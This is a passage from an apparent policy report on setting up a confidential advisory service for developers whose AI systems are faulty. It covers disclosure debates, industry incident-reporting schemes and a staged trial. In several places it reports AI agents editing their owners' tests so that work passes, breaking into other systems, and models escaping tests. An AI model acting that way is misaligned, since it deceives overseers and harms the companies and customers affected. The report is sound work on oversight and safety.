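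Publishing attack code seems to be worse than publishing a description. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* examined 473 flaws that attackers had used and found that attackers gained 47 days on average when someone published working code before the patch. Security teams also took longer to deal with such flaws, which casts doubt on the idea that publishing attack code makes them act faster. However, Kenna Security sells software that companies use to decide which flaws to fix first, and flaws that attract early attack code may be harder to fix anyway. The result does not contradict the 29 days that Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found, because they studied the vendors who write patches and Kenna Security studied the companies that install them.

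This evidence helps the service only indirectly, because none of the studies measured what share of readers meant harm, and many AI faults, unlike software flaws, have no patch. The studies do support publishing remedies more readily than attacks. But if publicity makes vendors act weeks sooner, a service that promises silence gives up that pressure, and a client could take its advice and then leave the fault unfixed. The service could replace some of the pressure by refusing further help to clients who don't act on earlier advice.

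### The cryptography dispute of 2026

Cryptographers, who design the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, have long favoured openness because they trust methods that many people have publicly tried and failed to break.

Anthropic followed that custom in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could hardly be better. Engineers are replacing today's methods with "post-quantum" ones, which should withstand quantum computers, and would much rather find a weak candidate before they adopt it.

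Other discoveries did affect systems in use, and the companies handled those very differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods, and they are withholding how and exactly when they found the weaknesses. They are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

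The companies could keep the attacks secret and still warn everybody because a remedy already existed. The official post-quantum standards use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses, so an organisation can switch to them without knowing what is wrong with the old methods. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Even a warning without details did some harm. The price of bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply after the government's announcement on 2 December, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, a Reuters story published by Geo News (2026).

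People disagree mainly about whether to keep looking for weaknesses. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this research, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the results. Reuters' sources say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused, but VandeHei says it is unclear whether all did. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work of this kind and whether to require that it see important findings first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to decide who sees what.

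Goldwasser accepts that researchers should hold back a dangerous discovery while people assess it and prepare a defence (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, likewise told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

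Goldwasser's argument is strong against the hope that nobody else will find the same weaknesses, since two companies had just found some separately, but it is weaker against the fear of theft. A spy can't steal a result that nobody has produced, and stealing a result is faster than working it out. The time saved depends on how far behind the thief is. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. If that gap applies to code-breaking too, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the head start it was supposed to protect.

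The service could decide what to publish the way the companies did. It can tell the public about a fault when the fault affects no system in use, or when everyone can apply the remedy without learning the attack. In other cases it would have to choose whom to tell, and risk leaks. The NSA's proposal would create another problem if it became law and covered outside advisers. An American adviser who found such a weakness in a client's system might have to show it to an intelligence agency first, so the service could not honestly promise that client confidentiality.

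### Whether help encourages recklessness

The calculation so far assumes that offering help does not create more risky projects (Premise 6). The moral hazard should be milder than it is with insurance, because the service would not pay for any losses. A founder whose agent ruined a customer's accounts would still face the lawsuit. But if a project went ahead because of the service, outsiders would bear some of its risk without having been asked.

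Scholars of nuclear weapons had the same worries about helping new nuclear states keep their weapons safe. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear locks discusses these objections, which Peter Feaver and Lewis Dunn had explored earlier. Help makes it easier to keep weapons ready for use. It may also look like acceptance, leading other governments to expect that the world will tolerate their weapons too and eventually help make them safer. The helper does best to threaten to refuse all help before a country builds a bomb, then to help once the bomb exists. But the threat won't deter anyone if everybody knows that the helper will give in.

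A small service has much less influence than a superpower. A government might well change its plans if it expected American support, but a founder is unlikely to start a company because a helpline exists. Advice could more plausibly affect smaller decisions, such as whether to let an agent run overnight or whether to release a product this month instead of next.

Road safety provides better evidence about such decisions. Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that American drivers responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, so that extra pedestrian deaths cancelled out the lives saved inside cars. Later work on seat belts did not support this. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used data on belt use across the United States and found that belts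 reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belt wearers drove more dangerously.

Anti-lock brakes turned out differently from seat belts. In an experiment in Munich in the 1980s, a taxi company fitted them to part of its fleet. Over three years, those taxis had about as many accidents as the rest. Observers who did not know which taxis had the new brakes saw the drivers of those taxis turn more sharply and get into more near-collisions. A likely reason is that better brakes, unlike seat belts, let drivers go faster. In his review *Risky business* (2000), James Hedlund concludes that people are more likely to adjust their behavior when they notice a safety measure and can gain by taking more risk. Safety advice looks more like anti-lock brakes than seat belts, because a founder would notice the advice and could earn money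 by releasing a product earlier.

Naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, may be a closer comparison because it helps people who are already doing something dangerous. Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee found that American laws widening access to it led to more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, with no overall fall in deaths. Daniel Rees and colleagues studied similar laws and found that deaths fell by about a tenth. The laws' overall effect is still unclear, because the two teams used different methods and periods and the drug supply was changing quickly when the laws took effect. Neither result makes it safe to assume that available help has no effect on people's behavior.

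A rough calculation shows how many new projects the service could encourage before it increased total risk. Suppose 1,000 risky projects would exist anyway, 100 of them ask for help, and advice cuts the risk of each by 30 per cent. That removes as much risk as 30 average projects create. Each new project that goes ahead because of the service, and takes its advice, adds 0.7 of an average project's risk, so the service reduces total risk as long as it encourages no more than 42 new projects. If the new projects are twice as dangerous as the average, perhaps because their founders had good reason to hesitate, the limit falls to 21. Even 21 would be a lot for a small helpline to encourage, but the assumed 30 per cent reduction may be too optimistic.

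The service could reduce moral hazard by setting conditions on its help, as the immunity for pilots does. For example, an adviser could help any client stop a dangerous agent but help restart it only after the client had fixed the fault. The service could also ask each client what it would have done without advice. Some clients would lie, but if many admitted that they would have cancelled their projects, the service would know it had a serious problem.

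### Advice as a badge or a shield

A client could also use the service to impress other people. The start-up might tell customers that an independent safety expert had advised it on its agent, when the adviser had only explained how to lock its tests away. The statement would be literally true, and customers might let the agent handle their payments because of it.

Confidentiality makes this worse. If the service never reveals who its clients are, it can't correct a client who exaggerates or even deny the claim of a company that has never contacted it. If it denied only false claims, everyone would soon learn that its silence meant a claim was true.

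The service should therefore state publicly that it never approves, certifies or clears any system, so that any claim of its approval is false, whoever makes it. Each client could also agree that if it mentions the service in public, the service may publish what it advised on that point. An honest client loses little by agreeing, because it can prevent publication by not mentioning the service.

The service needs a stricter rule for clients who cite its advice to regulators or courts. After an accident, a developer might argue that it took reasonable care because it had consulted experts, and show the judge one reassuring email. Under American law, a defendant who claims to have relied on a lawyer's advice generally gives up the right to keep the related conversations secret, so the other side can find out what the lawyer knew and what else the lawyer said. The service could write the same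 condition into its terms, so that a client who cited any of the advice in its defense would have to release all of it on that subject, including any warnings it ignored.

If a court treated every request for help as proof that a developer knew of a danger, lawyers would tell their clients never to ask. A fair rule would give developers credit only for acting on advice. That would work for a client whose name the service knows, but an anonymous client could accept the same terms and then break them, and the service couldn't hold anyone to them.

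## Designs for a service and who could run it

A service can enforce its terms only if it can find its clients again, so its design determines both what it can require of them and what it can promise them. At least six designs are plausible, ranging from a website to a government office.

### Published guidance and open tools

The simplest design is a website that offers advice without taking on clients. A developer looks up a symptom, answers a few questions about its system, and reaches a page of advice or a test to run on its own computers. Web servers normally record each visitor's internet address, so the operator should turn off this logging and let anyone copy the whole site. An undisclosed developer could then read it offline without revealing which page it needed.

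The operator would leave out anything it would not give to a criminal, such as methods for bringing out a model's hacking skills. The bookkeeping start-up would find the page on agents that edit their tests, and would then move its own tests to where its agent could not change them. The engineers on the state-backed project could read the same page without telling anyone what they work on. The fraud group could read it too, but would learn little that it could not find elsewhere.

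Failures of this design go unnoticed. No adviser is there to correct a founder who misreads a page, and the number of visitors is a poor guide to how many faults they fixed.

### Anonymous answers to written questions

In this design a client writes through Tor, receives a random code, and later logs in with it to read an adviser's reply, much as laboratory staff do with Third Opinion. The service deletes an exchange once it has been idle for a few weeks. Advisers refuse files that could identify the client and give no help that would be too dangerous to publish.

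The start-up would get slightly more from an adviser than from the website. The adviser could ask whether the start-up trains the model itself, and warn that the model may still tend to cheat even if the tests are locked away. The state engineers would risk prison for advice they could mostly have read online. The fraud group would get the same answer as the start-up and use up an hour of an adviser's time.

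An anonymous client can also stop replying partway through, leaving the adviser unsure whether the advice worked, and an American adviser may unknowingly help a party blocked under US sanctions. The service could reduce both problems by taking questions privately and publishing general answers on its website. A lawyer should first check whether the sanctions exemption for published information covers advice written in response to one person's question.

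### An emergency line for incidents

Someone whose agent is doing damage calls an adviser, who asks what the agent can reach and who can cut it off. Together they contain the agent and tell anyone already affected. The adviser closes the case once the agent has stopped, and refuses to help repair or restart it. The service then deletes the caller's number and keeps only the date, the type of incident and what worked.

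The start-up's message is an emergency only if the agent has already sent broken code to customers. The adviser would tell the founder to pause the agent and read the website. That advice would be more valuable to the state-backed project if its agent maintains a weapons system. The adviser would tell the fraud group to switch its agent off, which would be much better for the public than for the group.

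Stopping an agent can itself be dangerous. If the agent runs a hospital's drug pumps, disconnecting it before a nurse can take over might kill a patient, so the adviser may need to bring in someone who knows the equipment. The helpline may also encourage some founders to leave an agent running overnight.

Round-the-clock cover is expensive because keeping one adviser on duty takes five people, if each averages 35 of the week's 168 hours after holidays and illness. One adviser on duty is enough for a quiet service. If incidents arrive at random about once a week and last six hours, the chance that a second starts during any one of them is about 3.5 per cent. If they arrive about once a day, the chance is 22 per cent.

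### A confidential clinic for identified clients

At a clinic, the client gives its name and signs terms. Staff check it against sanctions lists and choose an adviser who is not working for a competitor. The adviser starts with tests that the client runs itself and asks for code only if they don't find the fault. A clinic is the best design for finding a flawed reward that has led an agent to cheat. It would turn away sanctioned parties, weapons projects and clients who had ignored earlier advice.

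The start-up is an ideal client, and the state engineers could not sign. The fraud group could register a shell company and use AI to build a convincing bookkeeping demonstration in an afternoon. The clinic couldn't check by calling the supposed customers, because an honest founder may not have told them about the fault. It could ask for two years of tax filings, which are harder to invent, but a company founded last month would not have any.

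The clinic's weakness is that it keeps names and faults in the same place. One subpoena, intruder or dishonest employee could expose every client.

### A split service

In a split service, a law firm or trust holds the client's name and does the sanctions check, while the adviser stores only a client number and the technical details. The client contacts each of them through a different channel. The adviser can ask the law firm or trust questions with short answers, such as whether client 31 competes with client 14 or belongs to a government.

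The adviser would refuse everything the clinic refuses, and also any file that would reveal the client's identity. This would rule out much of the work of repairing a model's training. The start-up would lose little because its agent needs only locked tests. The state-backed project would still have to tell a law firm who it was.

The fraud group would be more likely to succeed here than at the clinic, because each organisation holds only half of the evidence. The law firm sees a company with valid paperwork, while the adviser sees an agent that builds an unusual number of payment pages. Either should therefore be able to suspend a case without giving a reason. If somebody's life is in danger, the law firm should release the name only when the adviser and one of the firm's partners agree that the published exception applies.

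Each organisation also needs to know when the other has accidentally shared confidential information. CNCF TAG Security's *Embargo Policy*, a model rule for software projects, requires anyone who shares something by accident to report exactly what they shared and with whom. The incident is then reviewed to find out how to avoid repeating it.

### A government desk

A client could instead write to a government agency, which would file the request as an official record and might consult other agencies about it. The agency could offer things that private advisers can't, such as staff with security clearances or a promise to waive penalties. Engineers on a state-backed project could legally describe their system in detail to an agency of their own government, but describing it to a rival government's agency would reveal the system's weaknesses to an adversary.

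The start-up might submit its question if a statute barred the desk from passing it to regulators or the police. The fraud group would probably stay away. The desk would refuse whatever its government disapproved of, and what the government disapproves of can change with an election. A new administration might close the desk or demand files that earlier officials had promised to protect.

### How the designs compare

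The table rates each design against the six premises. Nobody has tested these designs side by side, so the ratings are judgements.

| Design | 1. Helps developers who lack expertise | 2. Cautious clients would use it | 3. Keeps secrets | 4. Adds little capability | 5. Avoids aiding malicious clients | 6. Avoids encouraging risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published guidance | Fair | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
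| Anonymous answers | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Emergency line | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Fair |
| Clinic | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Split service | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Government desk | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair |

Published guidance rates well largely because it does little for anyone, so counting good ratings would be a misleading way to compare the designs. Private anonymous answers seem to be the worst option, because they carry the legal risks of dealing with strangers but let advisers safely say little that they couldn't publish. Guidance, an emergency line and a split service complement one another better. A developer could read the guidance first, call the emergency line if its agent was doing damage, and give its name only if it needed help with a repair.

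### SAFE

Several organisations already handle part of this work or plan to. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses and turn them into general recommendations. On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published a draft for comment in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat helped write the draft.

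According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report any agent that broke into someone else's system, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report some near misses and preserve the agent's logs. A member could not escape this duty by explaining that its agent had mistaken a real system for a simulation. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give the deadlines:

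| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Sends SAFE a first report in confidence |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary account, unless legal, security or investigative reasons prevent it |
| 90 days | Reports on the repair |

The bookkeeping start-up would probably have nothing to report, because its agent edited the company's own tests and didn't break into anything. If the start-up did report the fault, SAFE would learn from it but would not send anyone to fix it. The 30-day public account would also alarm a founder who wants lasting confidentiality.

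The draft is modeled on NASA's reporting system for pilots. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA also compared an agent's logs to a flight recorder, but aviation handles pilots' reports and flight recorders separately. Pilots send NASA written accounts of their mistakes and get some protection from punishment. NASA's system does not cover accidents, after which flight recorders go to official investigators. SAFE would ask for evidence as detailed as a flight recorder's but, as Axios notes, would offer no formal legal protection to those who provide it. Another NVIDIA executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", though companies that disliked the idea had little reason to join.

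OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance behind SAFE when the draft came out, although their models had recently escaped tests and hacked other companies. Undisclosed developers could hardly take part in an exchange where participants are expected to give public accounts, and those hiding from a government might object that agencies could attend as observers. SAFE also still seems to be a draft.

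### Akrites

Akrites is further along. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on 25 June 2026 to coordinate repairs to open-source software. Its founding members include Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and two banks, Citi and JPMorganChase. They were responding to the large number of flaws being found with AI. The head of one member, Endor Labs, said that developers had patched fewer than 5 per cent of the thousands of confirmed flaws found in recent months.

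A shared response team takes in reports of software flaws, removes duplicates, confirms the rest and prepares patches before the flaws are disclosed. Perron (2026), who directs the team, wrote on a public mailing list in August that the team would not simply forward unchecked findings to the volunteers who maintain the software, and that it was still "shaping up".

An adviser could use an open-weight model on the service's own computers to help read a client's logs without sending them to another company. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation says in TFiR's *AI Finds Open Source Vulnerabilities in Hours* that Akrites prefers open-weight models for analysing flaws, partly for the same reason.

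Jonathan Corbet, who edits a news site about Linux, doubts that confidentiality still makes sense when many people can use AI to find the same flaw. He thinks embargoes may just delay the fixes. One programmer replied that, once the easy flaws are gone, finding real ones still takes an expert who knows the software. Chainguard's discovery of the PHP flaw in one night supports Corbet, although Chainguard had a hint and its staff are experts. His objection applies to keeping techniques secret but not to keeping a client's name secret, because nobody can discover the name by scanning code.

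Akrites has also promised to act as "maintainer of last resort" for important software with no active maintainer. Pipping (2026), a software developer, asked on the same mailing list how many weeks without a fix would make a maintainer inactive. A safety service would need a similar rule for how long to wait for a reply from the maker of a faulty open-weight model before it could publish a filter or a corrected version.

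Akrites requires members to contribute money and engineers, which excludes most small developers, though they benefit from the patches. It also deals only with flaws in open-source code, so it does not cover an agent that cheats because of how its owner trained it.

### Gold Eagle

The US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws, on 14 July 2026. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it, and the White House (2026) said it had already begun taking in reports and prioritizing them. According to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates, Gold Eagle sorts reports produced with AI and passes some of them to VINCE, CERT/CC's website for coordinating disclosure. Participation is voluntary, and VINCE accepts some anonymous reports. But Gold Eagle is not an emergency line, since *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), another law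 firm's briefing, explains that companies should keep reporting active incidents through other channels.

Cybersecurity Dive asked experts about it a month after the launch. Alex Stamos, a security executive, saw no need for it and wanted the government to restaff CISA instead. Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, thought it could help by removing duplicate reports and getting fixes to the right people. But she said that CERT/CC has too few analysts for the work, that the Treasury lacks the trust CERT/CC and CISA have built up, and that a single store of unpatched flaws is "a juicy target for adversaries". Dan Lorenc of Chainguard didn't expect anyone to report there first, but thought the government had an important role in telling people what to do about a flaw.

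Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration agency, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that getting companies to take part could be one of Gold Eagle's biggest challenges. Companies have a reason to hesitate because their legal protection is temporary. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits and public-records requests when they share information about threats. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul will not accept a long renewal without a provision on free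 speech.

A senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law, according to The Record. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, quoted in Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026), says some organisations stopped sharing information entirely during the 2025 lapse until they were sure the protections were back. A safety service should therefore put its promises in contracts and treat any legal protection as extra.

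K&L Gates also discusses the Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC. As a federally funded research centre, the institute must avoid conflicts of interest, which is meant to let companies trust it with their secrets. But it also owes its sponsor, the Defense Department, full disclosure of its affairs. Given that duty and the institute's attack on Tor, a developer hiding from the US government is unlikely to be reassured by the rule on conflicts of interest. At the end of July the government had not published confidentiality rules for what companies submit to Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle also covers only software flaws, which excludes most of what the three enquirers might ask about.

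### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

In June 2024 a group of AI policy researchers proposed extending coordinated disclosure from software flaws to dangerous abilities in AI models. A coordinator in the US government would receive evidence that a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or evade human control. Some developers would have to report such evidence, and independent researchers could volunteer it. The coordinator would pass serious reports to the agencies and companies best placed to prepare a defence before the public found out. In one of the proposal's examples, someone modifies an open-source biological design tool so that it is markedly better at designing pathogens, and the government starts work on countermeasures after being warned.

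Congress does not appear to have created the coordinator. The proposal would also have built on reporting rules in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The idea would still fill a gap for a safety service. If a client found that a public model could help people make a pathogen, no patch could remove that ability from copies already downloaded, so it would be useful to tell people who make vaccines or screen DNA orders. The proposal does less for the client, because it passes information from developers to defenders and offers no private help with making a system safer. A developer that had hoped to stay unknown might also become the subject of a government report.

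### Money, staff and liability

A small new non-profit should run the service rather than any of these bodies, which would be its partners. SAFE expects publicity, Akrites depends on large companies, and Gold Eagle belongs to a government. AIWI already has a private intake and a network of experts for Third Opinion, but developers may be reluctant to confide in an organisation that supports whistleblowers. The non-profit could report software flaws to CERT/CC or Akrites after reproducing them on its own systems, and give SAFE the lessons from its cases with all identifying details removed.

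Akrites began with seed money from a Linux Foundation fund, and the service could start with a similar grant. Unlike Akrites, it shouldn't borrow engineers from member companies, because the engineers would return to their employers knowing clients' secrets.

The service would also need protection from any donor large enough to give it orders. Suppose it keeps a reserve equal to half a year's costs. If a donor who provides 60 per cent of its income leaves, the reserve covers the lost income for ten months. If the donor provides 20 per cent, the reserve lasts two and a half years. Capping each donor's share of income at 20 per cent would let the service refuse a donor's demand and have time to find another donor.

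Vendors can also influence a service through the products it recommends. The SAFE draft sensibly says that no single vendor or industry segment should control its findings. But NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* announces the draft and then describes at length the security tools that NVIDIA and other members offer. Members may sincerely believe their own tools are the best remedy. A service whose advisers recommend products should take no money from the companies that make those products.

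A rough budget suggests that the service could be worth its cost. Suppose five advisers and their support cost $2.5 million a year, and between emergency calls the advisers can together spend 60 hours a week on other clients. If each case takes 20 hours, they would handle 150 cases in 50 weeks, at about $17,000 each. The start-up in the earlier example valued its repair at $50,000, so the help would be worth more than it cost even without counting any benefit to outsiders. Charging clients the full price would still be a mistake, because it would turn away the smallest teams and leave a payment record.

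Advisers will sometimes be wrong. A contract can limit what a client may claim if following an adviser's instructions wipes its records, but it can't stop a third party from suing, such as a hospital whose pumps failed. The service would need insurance, and the insurer would want to know about past cases. The insurer should agree in advance to accept counts and anonymised summaries, because sharing full files would create another way for them to leak. The 2015 information-sharing law would probably not help much either, because it covers cyber threats and defences against them, not problems such as an agent editing its owner's tests.

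### A staged trial

The service should spend its first three months testing how well it protects its clients' confidentiality. It could hire testers to try to break into its computers, and show outside experts the adviser's notes from realistic invented cases to see how often they could name the client. In the same period it would publish its guidance and its rules, including the exception for imminent danger. It should also survey small developers about the faults they have and whom they ask for help. Moussouris recommends that Gold Eagle record such a baseline because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped", and the service needs one for the same reason.

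For the next six months the service would run only the website and the emergency line. If it employs Americans, it should ask the US Treasury for a licence to advise callers who won't give their names, and require names until it has one.

The split service would then open for a year to known developers of ordinary products. Advisers would offer tests that clients run themselves and controls such as locked test files. They would not help repair a model's training until the end of that year, because such help carries the most risk and depends on identity checks that the service would not yet have tried on real clients.

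The thresholds in the next table are proposals. The service should set its own before it opens, while it has no results to defend.

| What to measure | Result that should stop or change the trial |
|---|---|
| Developers outside the large laboratories who ask for help | Fewer than 10 in the split service's year: close it and keep the website |
| Clients who say they would have asked openly | More than 9 in 10: become a public helpdesk |
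| Clients whose fault persists a month after advice | No fewer than among clients still waiting: end private advice |
| Paid impostors who obtain more than published advice | More than 2 in 20: suspend the split service until better checks are in place |
| Clients who say they would have cancelled their project without the service | More than 15 per cent: stop helping with new products |
| Client names that leak | One: take no new clients until an outside review ends. Two: close the private service |

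The 15 per cent limit comes from the earlier moral hazard calculation, in which a service with 100 existing clients could encourage up to 42 new projects before it increased total risk. Those 42 would be about 30 per cent of its 142 clients. The limit is half that share, which is safer because some clients will lie.

The comparison with waiting clients needs a fair number of cases. Suppose that 60 per cent of clients still waiting have the same fault after a month, compared with 30 per cent of those who got advice. With 40 clients in each group, the trial would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If advice reduced the share only to 45 per cent, the trial would need about 170 clients in each group to have the same chance. A small trial could miss a modest benefit, so the service should extend the comparison if the result is unclear, though clients with emergencies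 would never have to wait.

A trial of this size can't prove that the service keeps secrets. If 60 clients used it and no name leaked, the chance of a leak could still be nearly 5 per cent per client. The start-up's founder would stop asking if that chance reached 1 per cent, and it would take 299 clients without a leak to be 95 per cent confident that it was lower. Even then, some leaks might have gone unnoticed. Until the service had that many clients, the founder would have to judge it by its rules and by how well it withstood the testers' attacks.

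A small outside panel that sees counts but no names should decide whether to close the service, since the staff would be voting on their own jobs. The service should also set aside enough money at the start to close properly. Advisers would finish handling any open emergencies and return or delete clients' files, and the law firm would destroy its list of names unless a court had ordered the firm to keep it. The website could stay online for anyone to copy.
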